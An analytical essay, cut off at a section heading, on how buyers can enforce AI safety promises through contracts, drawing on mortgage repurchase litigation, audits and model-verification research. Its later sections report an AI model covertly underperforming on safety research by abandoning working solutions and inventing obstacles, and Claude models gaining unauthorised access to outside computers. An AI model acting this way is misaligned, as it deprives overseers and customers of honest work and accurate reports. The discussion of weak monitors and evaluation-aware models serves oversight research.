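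The government has shown that a large enough buyer can require a developer to fix a model by a deadline and to pay for its removal if the buyer ends the contract. It chose to attach these terms to political neutrality, but an agency could use them for a safety test. A veterans' hospital might give a developer 30 days to fix a model that failed the agreed test for dosage errors, which are much easier to measure than political neutrality. If the developer didn't fix it, the hospital could end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model. The same power can work against safety when a government demands fewer restrictions on a model.

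### Banks and large companies

Banks also have support from their regulators. In guidance issued in June 2023, the US banking agencies said that a bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and suggested that it negotiate audit rights, performance measures and controls on subcontractors. The guidance isn't binding, and a supplier can still refuse these terms. The agencies recognised that some banks have little negotiating power. Such a bank can accept the risk, find another supplier or do the work itself. The agencies added that negotiating as a group may sometimes give banks an advantage.

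The April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of banks' models excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to the National Mortgage Professional article. Banks must therefore rely on more general controls, including those for outside suppliers, which makes their contracts with AI developers more important. But without specific guidance, banks can't point developers to a detailed list of tests that their regulator expects.

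Among large companies, Microsoft requires suppliers to comply with its security and privacy programme. It also requires some suppliers of AI systems to be certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A supplier that doesn't comply risks losing future orders, much like a lender that Fannie Mae drops. A small software company that depends on Microsoft will get the certificate, but the standard covers the company's management system and sets no maximum error rate for its models.

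Microsoft is also an unusual buyer because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's models. Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic. The companies with the most commercial power over developers therefore have reasons to protect their investments and sales as well as their customers.

### One hospital against one developer

An ordinary buyer has much less bargaining power. A hospital group paying Anthropic $2 million a year would have accounted for about 0.006% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026.

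Suppose running the hospital group's tests on every version would cost the developer $10 million a year, and the developer earns $1 million a year in profit from each such customer. It won't agree to run them to keep one hospital group, or even five, but it should if more than ten would otherwise leave, provided that the tests cost the same however many customers rely on them.

Leaving also has to be worth the cost to the hospital group. If switching models costs $500,000 and the promise is worth $200,000 a year to the group, the switch pays for itself after two and a half years, but only if the new developer makes the promise. Three developers dominate the market, and a buyer that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic on standard terms spends the $500,000 without getting the promise.

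This could change quickly if one developer offered a testing promise. Dissatisfied customers could switch to that developer, so its rivals would have to match the promise or lose some customers. Buyers also have more power before they sign than afterwards, when they have built their systems around one model. A hospital group should therefore ask for the promise while it is still choosing a developer, and be wary of giving up its right to leave in exchange for a lower price.

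### Buying together

Buyers acting together may win terms that one buyer could not. The mildest form of joint action is publishing model clauses, such as the American Bar Association task force's sample contract. Model clauses save legal fees and give a small clinic a respectable document to start from. But a developer can refuse them as easily as any other clause, because buyers have not agreed to reject the deal if it does.

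A shared standard requires more of sellers. In June 2026, MISMO, the US mortgage industry's standards organisation, launched FRAME, an AI governance toolkit that includes a policy template, a risk assessment and an inventory of AI systems (MISMO, 2026). Chrisman Commentary (2026) reports that an industry group had made such a framework one of its priorities for the year because many smaller lenders didn't know where to begin, and stresses that FRAME isn't meant to create new regulation.

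Two months later, MISMO added a certification for mortgage products that contain AI. National Mortgage Professional's *MISMO Gives Lenders A New Test For Mortgage AI Vendors* (2026) describes it as an assessment of the practices behind the technology. If 300 lenders each spent $20,000 examining the same product, they would spend $6 million in total, and the vendor would have to answer 300 questionnaires. One certification could replace much of that duplicated work. Lenders would still have to find out how much a certificate proves, and whether it covers the model inside the product or only the vendor's handling of it.

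Neither FRAME nor the certification obliges lenders to buy only certified products. An agreement to do so would put far more pressure on vendors and developers, but it would also carry a legal risk. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements among buyers. A hospital that independently decides to insist on a published standard runs little legal risk, but competing hospitals that agree to boycott any developer that refuses could end up in court, even if their aim is to protect patients.

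Joint purchasing is often legal, and American hospitals already buy many of their supplies through purchasing groups. Until 2023, the US competition authorities had published guidance that they would not normally challenge a joint purchasing arrangement in health care if it accounted for less than 35% of sales of the product in its market and the purchases came to less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. Hospitals can no longer rely on those thresholds, but a group of hospitals would probably make up a very small share of a developer's sales, because developers sell the same models to almost every industry. A group that included most large banks, hospitals and software companies would need much more careful legal advice.

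Standards bodies have to be careful about antitrust law too, especially when sellers belong to them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturers were not immune from antitrust liability. Large AI developers could similarly misuse a safety standard by supporting tests that smaller competitors couldn't afford. To prevent this, a standards body should limit sellers' votes and be able to justify each test on safety grounds.

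Even a defensible arrangement may not survive a lawsuit. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, set up by the World Federation of Advertisers, created common definitions of harmful content so that advertisers could keep their adverts away from it. In August 2024, the social network X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott. The federation closed the alliance within days, before any court had ruled, citing the drain on its resources.

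A single large buyer faces much less of this risk because it can usually choose its own terms without making an agreement with a competitor. Freddie Mac can refuse every loan assessed with an untested model, whereas a thousand hospitals that agreed to refuse an untested model might have to defend themselves in court. A hospital group could instead ask for a clause that entitles it to any better safety terms the developer gives another customer. If enough buyers had this clause, one successful negotiation would improve all of their contracts without any agreement between them, but the developer would also be much more reluctant to grant the first request.

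## Proving that a promise was broken

Even a buyer powerful enough to win a safety promise has to detect a breach and then prove it to a judge or an arbitrator. The cost of doing both is the verification cost. Suppose the hospital group, whose contract caps the developer's liability at $2 million, has detected a breach. It has a 40% chance of proving the breach and a 90% chance that the developer can pay, and the delay reduces the money's value by a fifth. Its claim is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $2 million = $576,000. If experts and lawyers would cost more than that, the hospital group should not pursue the claim, and a developer that knows this has little to fear from breaking its promise.

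### Easy and hard breaches in mortgages

The easiest mortgage breach to prove was a missed payment early in the loan, because the payment record showed whether the money had arrived and no expert had to interpret it. A hidden second mortgage was a little harder to prove, but it usually appeared in the borrower's credit file.

A false income is much harder to prove. On a "stated income" loan, the lender wrote down what the borrower claimed to earn without asking for payslips or tax returns, so its file may contain nothing that contradicts the claim. The buyer has to find out years later what the borrower was earning at the time. An inflated appraisal is harder still, because an appraisal is an opinion. Two honest appraisers can differ by 10%, so a lower estimate made afterwards doesn't show that the original one was false.

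Researchers can sometimes detect a kind of lie across a whole market even when a court can't establish that any particular borrower lied. Piskorski and colleagues compared postal codes and found tens of thousands of false claims about who lived in a house. But in *U.S. Bank N.A. v DLJ Mtge. Capital, Inc* (2024), a New York trial judge wrote that such claims are "difficult, if not impossible to prove, without borrower testimony". Borrowers only state that they intend to move in, and a borrower who later changes their mind hasn't lied.

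### The 783 loans of HEAT 2007-1

That case is one of the few put-back claims to reach a full trial. It concerned a private-label trust called Home Equity Asset Trust 2007-1 (HEAT 2007-1). The trust closed in February 2007 with 5,149 loans from 28 lenders. DLJ Mortgage Capital, part of the Credit Suisse group, had chosen the loans and made the promises about them.

DLJ also had promises from the lenders, and it quickly used those that were easy to enforce. By the end of 2007 it had asked lenders to buy back 115 of the trust's loans because the borrowers had got into trouble almost immediately. The trust's own claim began four years later, in November 2011, when Freddie Mac's regulator sent the trustee, U.S. Bank, a list of 304 loans it considered defective. In December the trustee sent the list to DLJ and demanded that it buy back every loan that breached DLJ's promises, including those 304.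 The trustee listed 900 more in March 2012. DLJ agreed to buy back about 40 loans.

The trustee sued in February 2013. Its expert then reviewed 1,059 loans and judged 783 defective, but only 303 of these had been on the lists the trustee sent before suing. Two lower courts let it pursue the other 480 because the December letter had demanded the return of all defective loans and warned DLJ that more might follow.

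New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed them in *U.S. Bank National Association v. DLJ Mortgage Capital, Inc.* (2022). It ruled that the trustee had to identify each loan before suing over it. The contract referred throughout to the individual mortgage loan and set the repurchase price by that loan's balance. It also gave DLJ 90 days to fix or buy back a defective loan, which DLJ could hardly do without knowing which of more than 5,000 loans the trustee meant. The trustee could not sue again over more loans because the time for suing had run out.

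This is a sensible reading of the contract, but it made giving notice difficult for the trustee. The trustee had to know what was in a file to give notice of a defect, and its expert finished examining the files only during the lawsuit.

The trustee's one other argument for the 480 loans was that DLJ had itself discovered the breaches, which also obliged it to buy the loans back, with or without a letter. The judge accepted this for 34 loans on 31 December 2024, after a two-week trial in early 2023 and more than six months of written argument.

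| What happened to the 783 loans | Loans |
| --- | --- |
| Trustee withdrew the claim | 8 |
| Trustee gave no notice, and did not prove that DLJ had discovered a breach | 443 |
| DLJ had notice or knowledge, but the trustee did not prove a breach that mattered | 122 |
| DLJ liable | 210 |

The judge examined 332 loans for defects, and the trustee won on 63% of them. If the trustee had won at the same rate on the 443 loans without notice, it would have won on about 280 more. The actual number might have been lower, since the trustee may have listed the worst loans first, but the missing notices probably cost the investors more than the weaknesses in the evidence did.

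### Underwriting the loans again

To establish whether the loans were defective, each side hired an expert to re-underwrite them. This means reading the borrower's file and deciding again, under the lending rules that applied at the time, whether the lender should have made the loan. The two experts read the same files. The trustee's expert concluded that all 783 loans were in breach. DLJ's expert conceded none, though he could not defend 107 of them.

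Some of those files ran to thousands of pages. The trustee's proposed findings about individual loans came to 1,805 pages, and DLJ's came to 2,410. Neither side could find the final version of the loan schedule, which listed the facts whose accuracy DLJ had guaranteed, so they had to use the closest surviving file.

Most of the trustee's findings depended on information from after the lender made the loan, such as bankruptcy records and official salary statistics. DLJ objected that the lender could not have known any of this. The judge admitted the evidence, but gave it weight only where it fitted the rest of the file. In one successful claim, a 2006 tax return that the borrower later handed over showed monthly debt payments at 234% of income. In another claim, the trustee's evidence that the borrower had misstated their job was a 2015 phone call in which someone called Monique said that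 the borrower "did not work there". But the lender had confirmed the job with the employer's payroll department in 2006, and the trustee dropped the claim after the trial.

The trustee had to show both that a statement was false and that the breach had a material adverse effect, meaning that it had significantly increased the loan's risk of loss. The borrower didn't need to have defaulted. In one case that clearly qualified, a lender had added up a borrower's payslips wrongly, and debt payments took 77% of income when the limit was 50%. But DLJ was not liable for a loan whose schedule gave a credit score of 626 when the real score was 526, because the real score was still within the lender's rules and the trustee had not explained why the difference mattered. The judge also did not hold DLJ liable for several loans that exceeded a limit by less than 5%, but warned that this was not a general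 rule.

### Why general laxity was not enough

The trustee had plenty of evidence that DLJ bought loans carelessly. Staff described the company's checks as a "joke" and "broken", and called stated-income loans "liar loans". To keep a lender's business, DLJ sometimes bought loans it knew were ineligible. It reviewed 3% to 5% of its purchases each month, and for some lenders more than 20% of the sampled loans had critical defects.

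None of this showed that DLJ had discovered a breach in a particular loan. If 20% of a lender's loans are defective, a pool of 100 from that lender will contain about 20 bad ones, but the percentage doesn't show which ones they are. The contract's only remedy was to buy back specific loans, and the judge called the dispute "a tree-by-tree fight". The judge also refused to treat the knowledge of a loan-servicing company in the same corporate group as DLJ's own. That ruling affected 75 loans.

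Kasowitz, the trustee's law firm, reports a $66.6 million judgment, or about $317,000 for each of the 210 loans. A settlement for almost the same amount became final in February 2026, 19 years after the trust closed.

Later rulings have not made such claims easier. In *US Bank NA v EquiFirst Corp* (2025), a New York appeals court held that a clearly worded notice clause did not give a trustee a separate claim against one of these lenders for failing to report breaches. In May 2026, the state's highest court declined to hear an appeal (*U.S. Bank Natl. Assn., etc. v EquiFirst Corp*).

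A hospital group could avoid several of these problems through the terms of its contract. If the contract treats the model version, rather than each answer, as the defective item, the group can give notice once instead of listing 5,000 wrong summaries. An incident-reporting clause needs its own remedy, such as a fixed payment for each late report. It should also cover incidents that the developer's affiliates and contractors know about.

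### Three kinds of promise about a model

Most promises about loans concerned the state of a loan on one day. Promises about an AI model vary more, and the buyer needs different evidence for each kind.

| Kind of promise | Example | Who has the evidence | What would prove a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | "We ran every test in Schedule A on this version." | The developer | A missing or incomplete test record |
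| Service | "Every answer comes from the version you approved." | The developer or the cloud company | Answers that don't match that version's |
| Behaviour | "The model makes at most one dosage error per 1,000 records." | The hospital | Too many errors in a large enough sample |

The right wording could make a process promise the easiest kind to check, even though the hospital group can't see inside the developer's offices. In the HEAT case, one lender's rules required three cancelled cheques in the file before the lender could ignore a debt. The file contained only two, which was a breach, and nobody had to investigate the borrower to prove it.

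A developer could similarly promise to deposit the complete test log and a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an independent company before each release. If the log wasn't there on the release date, the hospital group could prove the breach by calling the company. The deposit would also solve the problem of the lost loan schedule. A developer could forge a log, but that would be fraud, which has much more serious consequences than an ordinary breach.

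Even a complete log doesn't show that the tests were any good, and a developer under commercial pressure may prefer Schedule A to list tests that its models pass easily.

### Is this the model the buyer is paying for?

A supplier can save money by secretly answering some requests with a smaller model, or with a compressed copy of the one it promised. The answers may look fine, so a hospital could keep relying on safety tests that were run on a different model.

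In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin designed a statistical test for whether a supplier is running the model it promised. The user repeatedly sends the same prompts to the supplier and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77.4% of the alterations they tried, which included compression and further training. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had released, while false alarms alone would have produced one or two.

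These error rates are good enough to raise suspicion but a bit weak as evidence in a lawsuit. If 100 of 1,000 suppliers had altered their models, the test would flag about 77 of them and 45 of the other 900, so 63% of the flags would be correct. If the flagged suppliers were tested again on fresh answers, about 96% of the second flags would be correct, assuming the second test was equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's. But a mismatch isn't necessarily a breach, because the supplier may have added a watermark or compressed the model in a way that the contract allows.

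The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which anyone can download for Llama but not for Claude or GPT. Without such a copy, the hospital group would have to save several thousand answers when it approves the model and compare later answers with those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai, Shi and colleagues, found that tests that use only the model's text do poorly when the supplier substitutes the model on only some requests or changes it subtly. Tests work better with the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, but many suppliers don't reveal them.

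Cryptography could eventually settle whether a supplier used the model it promised. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a supplier commit to one model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. The customer doesn't need to trust the supplier or judge the text. The drawback is the overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

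Spot checks might make that affordable. Suppose a hospital group buys a million summaries a year at one cent each, or $10,000, and that proving a summary costs up to 95 cents. Proving all of them could cost $950,000, but proving 1,000 chosen at random would cost at most $950. If the supplier had used a cheaper model for only 1% of the summaries, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of those. This works only if the supplier has to commit to its model and keep the necessary records before it learns which summaries the hospital group will pick.

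A proof of this kind shows which model answered, but not whether the model is safe. It would be most useful combined with a process promise. If the test log and the proof carry the same fingerprint, the hospital group knows that the developer tested the model that is summarising its records.

### Does the model behave as promised?

It is easy to prove that a developer broke an absolute promise about its model's behaviour, which is why developers won't make such promises. If a developer warrants that its model will never recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug, a buyer can prove a breach with one saved summary that recommends a higher dose.

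Proving that a developer broke a promise about an error rate takes more work. Suppose the hospital group wants an 80% chance of catching a breach and accepts a 5% chance of making a false accusation. If the developer promised no more than one dosage error per 1,000 records, someone would have to check about 1,100 records if the true rate is five per 1,000, and about 9,000 if it is two. At three minutes a record, checking 9,000 would take a nurse 450 hours. The developer could then argue that the hospital's own instructions to the model caused some of the errors.

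Sampling doesn't work for rare disasters, because a buyer can't wait for several to happen. The buyer needs someone to judge the risk beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a detailed attempt to do this. It argues, among other things, that severe hidden misalignment, meaning dangerous goals that nobody intended, is "very unlikely" in the company's models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident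 that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen Anthropic's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, so an ordinary buyer with only the public version would have been too optimistic about it.

This was a fairly light review of a single document. METR had much more access for two further reports in November, but the results were no easier to use in a contract dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If Anthropic had promised a customer that it would report any crossing, the customer would have to prove that one was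 more likely than not, and METR's finding that it was plausible would not be enough.

The customer might not see the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but it means a buyer has to rely on METR's word. Even the experts at METR and Anthropic who had seen all the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

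Better evaluators would only partly solve this, because the promises themselves are hard to test. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. For example, if a developer promised that a disaster was "very unlikely" and it happened anyway, the developer could reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. For now, a buyer should use its bargaining power to get promises about tests and records.

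### When the work looks normal

Buyers watch their models at work all day, which should help them notice bad behaviour, but much less so if a model does poor work that looks like an honest effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), for example, OpenAI described how staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without disclosing it.

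To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The lower rate on safety work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

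A customer that saw only the 10% would probably conclude that the tasks were hard, because the shortfall appears only in comparison with the 16%. Any customer can make such a comparison by describing the same task in two ways, but it would need about 490 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The customer would also have to guess which difference between the descriptions matters. A hospital might compare summaries for old and young patients but never think to compare records that mention a lawsuit with records that don't.

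### Audits and certificates

One audit can replace hundreds of separate investigations, as one certification of a mortgage product can. An auditor could also see records that the developer would never show to 500 customers. Audits can therefore greatly reduce the cost of verification if they are done well.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is about the best that anyone does today, and it relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Models also change so fast that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper therefore recommends that each finding include its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer hold. For a hospital group, this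 means a certificate should name the model version, and a new version should cancel it.

Certification has gone wrong in older industries. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited eight times over roughly ten years and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The court held that EU law imposed no general duty to do these things, although a certifier had to act if it saw signs of a problem.

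An AI audit could fail in much the same way. The developer would know when the auditors were coming, and the model might recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An audit clause should therefore give the auditor the right to arrive unannounced and to examine raw records of the model's ordinary work.

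Another certifier, TRUSTe, sold privacy seals to websites and promised to check them every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* had already found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious companies had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were not strict enough to keep them out. A buyer who trusted the seal would have been worse off than one who ignored it, much like a mortgage investor who trusted an unenforced warranty.

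Certifiers also depend on the companies they check. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

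METR's reviews criticise Anthropic on important points, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR tells the company what it wants to hear. But Gyges is right that voluntary access is fragile. If customers' contracts required Anthropic to keep an independent evaluator, removing the evaluator would be a breach that is easy to prove.

### Whether better records would solve the problem

A defender of contractual enforcement can reply that proving a breach will keep getting cheaper. AI systems record their work automatically, whereas the HEAT experts had to rely on old and incomplete files. AI can also review records faster than people can. An expert team took years to review 1,059 loans, and a modern model could go through the same files in days.

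Anthropic's experience supports this up to a point. In 2026 it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, which is more than any team of people could have read. The review found no further cases as serious.

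But the initial search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. During those months, Anthropic would not have broken a promise to report incidents within 72 hours of any employee learning of them, because nobody knew about this one. Searching records cheaply doesn't help if the search leaves out the relevant ones, so a contract should say which records the developer must keep and search, and how often. Relying on a developer's own model to look for that model's misconduct is also awkward.

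Shared incident data would help most with faults that a single buyer could mistake for chance. Suppose 500 hospitals each process 1,000 records a month, and the model makes two dosage errors per 1,000 records instead of the promised one. A typical hospital sees two errors when it expected one. Even a model that met the promised rate would make two or more errors in about a quarter of months, so the hospital may blame its staff instead of the model. Together, the hospitals see about 1,000 errors when they expected 500, a difference too large to be chance.

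When hospitals use the same version of a model, an error rate measured across all of them is good evidence for each. They would still need to count errors in the same way and have contracts that let them share the results. Someone would also have to run a shared database, which no single hospital has much reason to pay for.

The contract can also specify which side loses out when evidence is missing. A clause could require the arbitrator to assume that the developer never ran a test if it doesn't produce the log within ten days of a request. An honest developer could easily accept this, since it already has the log. The hospital group would no longer need to prove what happened inside another company.

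## Late claims, insolvent sellers and downturns

A buyer that can prove a breach still has to claim before a legal deadline, from a seller that can still pay. Many buyers of mortgages failed to do this because rising house prices hid the defects until the crash. By the time they looked for defects, some deadlines had passed and many lenders had closed. The enforcement lag is the time between a breach and its remedy.

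### Six years from the sale

New York law governs many mortgage contracts and gives a party six years to sue over a breach. In *ACE Securities v. DB Structured Products* (2015), the parties disagreed about when the six years begin.

DB Structured Products, a Deutsche Bank company, sold a pool of loans on 28 March 2006, and the loans went into a trust the same day. Early in 2012, two funds that had invested in the trust told the trustee that the seller had broken its promises about the loans. The trustee took no action, so the funds sued on 28 March 2012, exactly six years after the sale. The trustee took over the lawsuit that September.

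The trustee argued that the seller broke the contract each time it refused to buy back a defective loan, so a new six-year period began with each refusal. The trial judge agreed. Other courts had split on the question, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. An appeals court then ruled for the seller. The funds had sued on the last day allowed, but the court also found that they had no right to sue by themselves and had not given the seller the required 90 days' notice.

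In June 2015, New York's highest court confirmed that the time limit for suing had started to run on the day of the sale. Simpson Thacher's *New York Court of Appeals* (2015) sets out the reasoning, though the firm argued the appeal for the seller. The seller had promised that certain facts about the loans were true on 28 March 2006. If they were false, it broke its promise that day, whether or not anybody knew. Buying back a loan was the remedy for that breach, not a second promise. The court pointed out that a loan can default after 10 or 20 years for reasons unrelated to its original description, so a seller would be unlikely to guarantee it for life.

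Under the ruling, a seller benefits when its defects stay hidden. Because of the 90-day notice period, the buyer in this deal had to find the bad loans and write to the seller by the end of December 2011, and it had no reason to look for most of the time before 2007. A buyer can't easily solve this problem by changing the contract's wording, because in 2018 the same court refused to enforce a clause meant to start the limitation period later.

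A promise about future conduct gives the buyer more time to sue. Suppose a developer promises in January 2027 to run the agreed tests before every new version, then skips them in March 2029. The six-year limit would run from that breach, so the buyer could sue until March 2035. If the developer had only stated in January 2027 that it had already tested the model, the six years would run from that January. Other states have different limits, so the contract's choice of law matters.

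### Eleven years from demand to decision

Claiming early doesn't guarantee early payment. MBIA, a bond insurer, guaranteed payments to investors in a trust that closed on 30 April 2007 and held 15,615 second mortgages with a total balance of nearly $900 million. The seller was DLJ, the Credit Suisse company that also lost the HEAT 2007-1 case. Loans making up 51% of the original balance defaulted, and MBIA paid the investors hundreds of millions of dollars.

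MBIA sent the first of 48 demand letters in July 2009 and sued that December. Nine years later, an appeals court ruled that a trial was needed to decide what two warranties meant. The trial took two weeks. The New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, decided *MBIA Ins. Corp. v Credit Suisse Sec. LLC* (2020) on 30 November 2020, more than 13 years after the deal closed.

The judge found that 51.5% of the loans were materially defective, based on a sample of several hundred. Before the deal, Credit Suisse had complained to the original lenders about some of the same loans and collected money for them. It then kept the loans, put them in the trust and argued in court that nothing was wrong with them. MBIA had asked for a promise that the loans involved no fraud but did not get one. The judge remarked on how many years it had taken MBIA to obtain relief and suggested that such a promise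 might have been a faster route.

A penalty deters less when it comes after a long delay. In the invented example where a breach costs the developer an expected $288,000, the developer values each future dollar at 80 cents, which allows for a delay of a little over two years at 10% annual interest. At that rate, a dollar due in 11 years is worth only 35 cents, which would reduce the expected cost to $126,000. A court can add interest to compensate, but that doesn't affect the people who made the decision. A manager who earned a bonus on bad loans in 2006, for example, had little to fear from a judgment in 2020. McCoy and Wachter write that those responsible for such loans had often left long before anyone made a claim.

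Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected sooner, but they were also slow to make some of their claims. They did not finish their claims on loans from before 2009 until the end of 2013, and did so then only because the acting head of their regulator insisted. Between 2011 and 2014, sellers received requests to repurchase loans from as far back as 1985.

### Letting claims expire

Sellers complained that they could never be sure a loan would not be returned to them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded with a rule for loans sold to them from January 2013. Once a borrower has made 36 monthly payments in a row on time, the companies can generally no longer return the loan. In May 2014 their regulator relaxed the rule to allow two payments that were 30 days late, but none that was 60 days late.

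A default after three years of on-time payments is more likely to come from a lost job than from a false description of the loan. A time limit on claims also gives the buyer a reason to check loans soon after the sale, when a claim can still influence how the seller behaves.

In 2016 the two companies added independent dispute resolution, in which a neutral third party decides whether the seller must take a loan back. Goodwin says private buyers sometimes ask for arbitration too, because it can be quicker than court and the parties can choose an arbitrator who knows the subject. Sellers ask for expiry dates, citing the 36-month rule as precedent. One recent agreement had a six-month limit, which Goodwin considers too short for ordinary loans.

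Arbitration should suit AI contracts well, and Anthropic already requires it of most customers. The 36-month rule would work badly for AI, because a good record is much weaker evidence about a model's worst failures than about a borrower's ability to pay. If a hospital group buys a million summaries a year, and a flaw in the model causes a fatal error once in ten million summaries, there is a 74% chance that the group will see no such error in three years. Its claim would then expire with the flaw still there.

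A better rule would set a different time limit for claims under each promise. The hospital group can check on release day whether a test log is missing, so a claim over the log could reasonably expire after a few months. A claim over an injured patient should last at least as long as the patient can sue the hospital.

### Lenders that could not pay

In 2007, 169 mortgage lenders failed, most of them independent companies that weren't banks. Ownit Mortgage Solutions, one of the first to fail, had closed in December 2006 after receiving more requests to buy back loans than it could handle. High buyback demands also contributed to New Century's failure, and some of the demands on failed lenders went unpaid.

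These companies kept very little money of their own. They borrowed from banks to make loans, sold the loans, and repaid the banks with the proceeds. When a buyer returned a loan, the lender had to pay the full price at once.

A hypothetical lender sells $2 billion of loans a year and has $30 million of its own money. Buyers return 2% of the year's loans, or $40 million. Those loans would now sell for 70% of their balance, so the lender has lost $12 million, which it could survive. But it needs $40 million in cash to buy the loans back, and the banks that used to lend to it have stopped because they are worried about the same loans. The lender closes even though its assets may still exceed its debts.

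The remedy therefore became least valuable just when most buyers wanted it. The first buyers to return their loans got their money back, which made it less likely that the others would. A buyer was much safer if a large bank stood between it and the lender, because the largest banks survived years of claims.

### Loose in a boom, strict in a bust

A put-back works like an option to sell a loan at its original price, so buyers ignored false descriptions while prices rose and looked hard for them once prices fell. McCoy and Wachter call this pattern procyclical because loose enforcement in a boom and strict enforcement in a bust make both worse.

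The banks' accounting added to the problem because they based their reserves for repurchases on losses they had already suffered. They had hardly any losses in the boom, so their reserves were small, and they had to build them up after the crash, when money was scarce.

Lenders then became very cautious. McCoy and Wachter cite an estimate that lenders would have made 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014 if they had applied the standards of 2001, before the worst excesses. Another estimate is that the home ownership rate in 2010–2013 was 2.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under those standards.

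Fear of liability probably explains a real part of this tightening, though not all of it. It is difficult to tell how much the put-backs caused, because unemployment was high, new lending rules were arriving, and neither estimate isolates the effect of repurchase fears. One study connected tighter standards to the changing likelihood of repurchase requests, and large banks said publicly that they were cutting back to avoid such requests. These banks also feared triple damages on government-insured loans. Wells Fargo, for example, raised its minimum credit score for some of these loans from 600 to 640.

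Lenders with little capital took over much of the business that the banks gave up. They had no old claims to settle and little to lose from new ones. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require such lenders to have capital worth at least 6% of their assets, but loans they have sold no longer count as assets. A lender that holds $500 million of loans would need $30 million of capital. If it had sold $10 billion of loans over three years and buyers returned 2% of them, it would have to pay $200 million to buy them back.

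Strict enforcement can therefore drive out the sellers that are able to pay. McCoy and Wachter found no evidence that investors tried to prevent this by paying less for loans from thinly capitalised sellers, whose promises were worth less.

### Reserves that grow in good years

McCoy and Wachter propose that lenders build up reserves during booms, a technique called dynamic provisioning. While credit is growing quickly, lenders must use a formula to set aside money as if a downturn had already begun. They can spend it when the downturn comes.

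Suppose a lender sells $1 billion of loans a year for five years. Buyers return almost none, so a reserve based on past losses stays close to zero. Then prices fall, and repurchases cost the lender 1.5% of the $5 billion of loans it has sold, or $75 million. Under dynamic provisioning, it would have set aside $15 million a year, enough to cover the full $75 million.

The formula's main advantage is that it makes even an optimistic lender hold a reserve against falling house prices. It does less to encourage care, because a flat charge of 1.5% costs a careful lender as much as a careless one. To reward care, the formula would have to charge less for loans that the lender had properly checked.

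US regulators have not adopted dynamic provisioning. A 2016 accounting standard goes partway by requiring lenders to record a loan's expected lifetime losses when they make the loan. But lenders expect small losses in a boom, which is the problem the dynamic provisioning formula was meant to avoid.

### When the harm outlives the model

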